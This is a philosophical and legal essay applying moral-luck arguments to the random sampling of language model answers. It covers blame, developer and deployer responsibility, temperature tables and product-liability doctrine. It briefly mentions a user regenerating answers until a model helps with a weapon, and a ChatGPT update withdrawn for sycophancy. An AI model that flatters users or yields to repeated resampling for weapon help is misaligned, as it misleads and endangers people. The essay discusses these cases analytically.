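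Two conversations with the same model, prompt and settings can produce different answers, "tell" in one and "hide" in the other. The conversations are identical until the answer is sampled, so anyone judging the character behind the answers should reach the same verdict on both, just as Dee and Dum are equally wicked.

The comparison is imperfect, because Dee and Dum had both fired before luck affected the outcome. With a one-word answer, luck enters before there is any advice, so the model really does different things in the two conversations. This is closer to Mele's problem of present luck. Nagel reports Joel Feinberg's relevant remark that a coughing fit can interfere with a person's decision as surely as with the path of his bullet. It is therefore fair to call "hide" the worse advice, but not to conclude that it came from a worse adviser.

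The verdict is less clear if values belong to single conversations. Suppose a model happens to sample a callous premise in its first line and then builds on it for a page. By the end, it may be disposed to answer further questions more callously than in another conversation that began with the same prompt. This difference is due to luck, but Nagel points out that luck in temperament and upbringing also shapes people, and that others still judge them for what they are like.

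### Whether blame should follow the draw or the distribution

One defence of punishing Dee more is that a successful attempt was probably more wholehearted. Lewis agrees that wholehearted attempts deserve more punishment, but thinks success is too unreliable a sign of this to use when a court has better evidence.

A harmful answer from a model is evidence about its rate of harmful answers. A model with a rate of one in 1,000 is 100 times as likely to give such an answer as a model with a rate of one in 100,000, so a single case is a good reason to investigate. Once somebody has measured the rate precisely, one more answer adds almost no information about it.

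Lewis suggests that the law runs a disguised lottery. Suppose every attempted murderer had to face the same risk of death that he imposed on his victim. A man who created an 80% risk would draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw would mean execution. A court could replace the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, in which the criminal dies if the stand-in victim does. Or it could treat the original crime as the re-enactment, so that the criminal dies if his victim died and otherwise serves a short prison sentence, as happens now. Lewis thinks this existing practice is probably unjust but admits that he cannot say why.

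The re-enactment would be absurd for a human crime, but it is easy for a model. An investigator with the same version, prompt and settings can run the conversation 10,000 times and count the harmful answers. A court judging a person may have little to go on except what happened once. Being able to measure a model's risk directly removes the main excuse for letting blame depend on which answer was sampled.

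Blame should depend on the distribution and on what the people responsible knew about it, but compensation should depend on the actual outcome. The brother should be compensated for his loss because relatives of a patient whose doctor drew "tell" did not suffer it.

Blaming the model might also achieve nothing. The philosopher Moritz Schlick thought that asking who is responsible means asking where a reward or punishment would change future behaviour. Reprimanding a model in a finished conversation does not change how it behaves in later ones. Retraining could, and the developer decides whether to retrain. R. Jay Wallace objects that accounts like this leave out what blame is about, which is a wrong someone has done. Showing that a penalty would work does not prove that the developer deserves it, so the brother still has to show what the developer did wrong.

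### The people who set the rate

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) lists random generation among the technical features of language models that affect whether anyone can assign responsibility. It also argues that a model's appearing to be a counsellor when it is a statistical predictor encourages a "responsibility gap". Randomness makes it impossible to say in advance which patient will get a bad answer, but it does not prevent anyone from identifying who trained the model, chose the temperature or decided to release it.

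The number of harmful answers is predictable across many conversations. If a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation in 1,000, and the conversations are independent, a million conversations will contain about 1,000 harmful answers, and almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. A hospital that holds 100 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing any. The hospital is therefore subject to the kind of luck Nagel describes, like his driver with bad brakes. The developer is more like the owner of an enormous fleet of trucks who knows roughly how many children they will hit each year.

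Developers can change this total, and so can deployers, the companies that build products on a model. The table assumes that the model has two possible single-token answers, one safe and one harmful, and that it gives the harmful one with a probability of one in 1,000 at temperature 1.

| Settings | Chance of a harmful answer | Expected cases in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, one answer | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
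| Temperature 2, one answer | about 3% | about 31,000 |
| Temperature 0.5, one answer | about 1 in a million | about 1 |
| Temperature 1, ten attempts allowed | about 1% that at least one is harmful | about 10,000 |
| Temperature 1, majority of three answers | about 3 in a million | about 3 |

A company that doubles the temperature to make its chatbot livelier would produce about 30,000 additional harmful answers, and it could calculate this beforehand. A user who presses "regenerate" until the model agrees to help with a weapon has selected that answer himself, so he cannot call it bad luck. The deployer that allowed unlimited attempts shares the responsibility.

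These calculations fail if the harmful answers do not come from chance. A rate of one in 1,000 could also mean that the model always fails with one rare kind of user, such as people who describe their suicidal plans indirectly. Lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote would then help nobody. The developer could also have foreseen more than the total harm, since tests on that kind of conversation would have shown who was in danger. An average rate is therefore a poor basis for assigning blame until somebody has checked how the failures are distributed.

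What a developer ought to have known depends on what "the risk" means. Lewis distinguishes the objective chance of harm, the estimate a very well-informed observer could reasonably make, the estimate that the person's own information supported, and what the person actually believed. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is one in 1,000, and a developer tests the model 300 times. The developer has a 74% chance of seeing no harmful answer. If the developer then announces that the model is safe, it may sincerely believe this, but its tests rule out only rates above about 1%. Its belief is no excuse, because the burden of more testing was small compared with the harm at stake.

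A developer is not automatically to blame for a known rate of bad advice. One poor restaurant recommendation in 1,000 is trivial, and even a medical product with that rate might do good if it replaced advisers who err more often. The brother's complaint is strongest if the developer could have lowered the rate at a reasonable cost and chose not to.

Developers do sometimes act on such problems. Aalto University's article mentions that a ChatGPT update was withdrawn for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The company had the power to withdraw the version, and the pattern was reason enough to do so, whether or not the model was at fault for any single flattering reply.

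The doctor is also responsible, because she chose what to tell the patient. The model's answers to her question were split, and she asked only once and followed the answer she got, so her choice depended on chance. If she had asked a few more times, she would have seen that the case was close.

### Rare bad answers in product liability law

American law often makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. Anderson Kill, a law firm, explains that a manufacturing defect is an error in how a product was built, while a design defect is an error in how it was designed. A bottle that explodes because of a bubble in its glass has a manufacturing defect, whereas a whole line of bottles with glass too thin for fizzy drinks has a design defect. Someone claiming a manufacturing defect usually does not have to show that the company was careless, but for a design defect, many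 courts require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

A bad answer that a model gives one time in 1,000 looks to the user like the single bad bottle, since nearly all the other answers were fine. It also resembles the bottles with thin glass, because every copy of the model has the same weights and the same probability of producing that answer.

Legal definitions do not settle the matter easily. The American Law Institute publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. As The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* explains, the third Restatement of torts defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and so from the manufacturer's evident intention. The article objects that this approach overlooks a structural difference between malfunctions in physical goods and failures in intangible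 ones. The approach also makes an older test based on consumer expectations redundant.

Sampling makes it hard to apply the definition of a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design, because the intended design can be read in two ways. If it is the behaviour the company describes publicly, a harmful answer departs from it. If it is the trained model together with its decoder, a harmful answer is one of the results the design produces at a known rate. The second reading seems better, because the company chose to sample and could measure the effects. A manufacturing defect would then be something like a server mistakenly run at temperature 2 when the design specified 1. Under the older test, the question would instead be whether the answer was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect.

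Plaintiffs have mostly focused on design. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), they commonly treat the AI system as everything users encounter, including its interface, default settings, safeguards and marketing, and argue that the company's design choices are the defect. This approach also allows claims against several companies involved in the same product. Courts are still deciding which AI applications are products and which are services, though Anderson Kill notes that the plaintiffs in three chatbot lawsuits, *Garcia*, *Peralta* and *Raine*, all describe the chatbot as a product.

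If courts accept the design approach, repeated sampling could become important evidence. A claimant could run the model thousands of times as the company sold it, then again with a lower temperature or an added safeguard. If harmful answers fell from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 with little loss of usefulness, the claimant would have a strong argument that a reasonable alternative existed. The company could use the same kind of evidence to show that the change made the model refuse many harmless requests.
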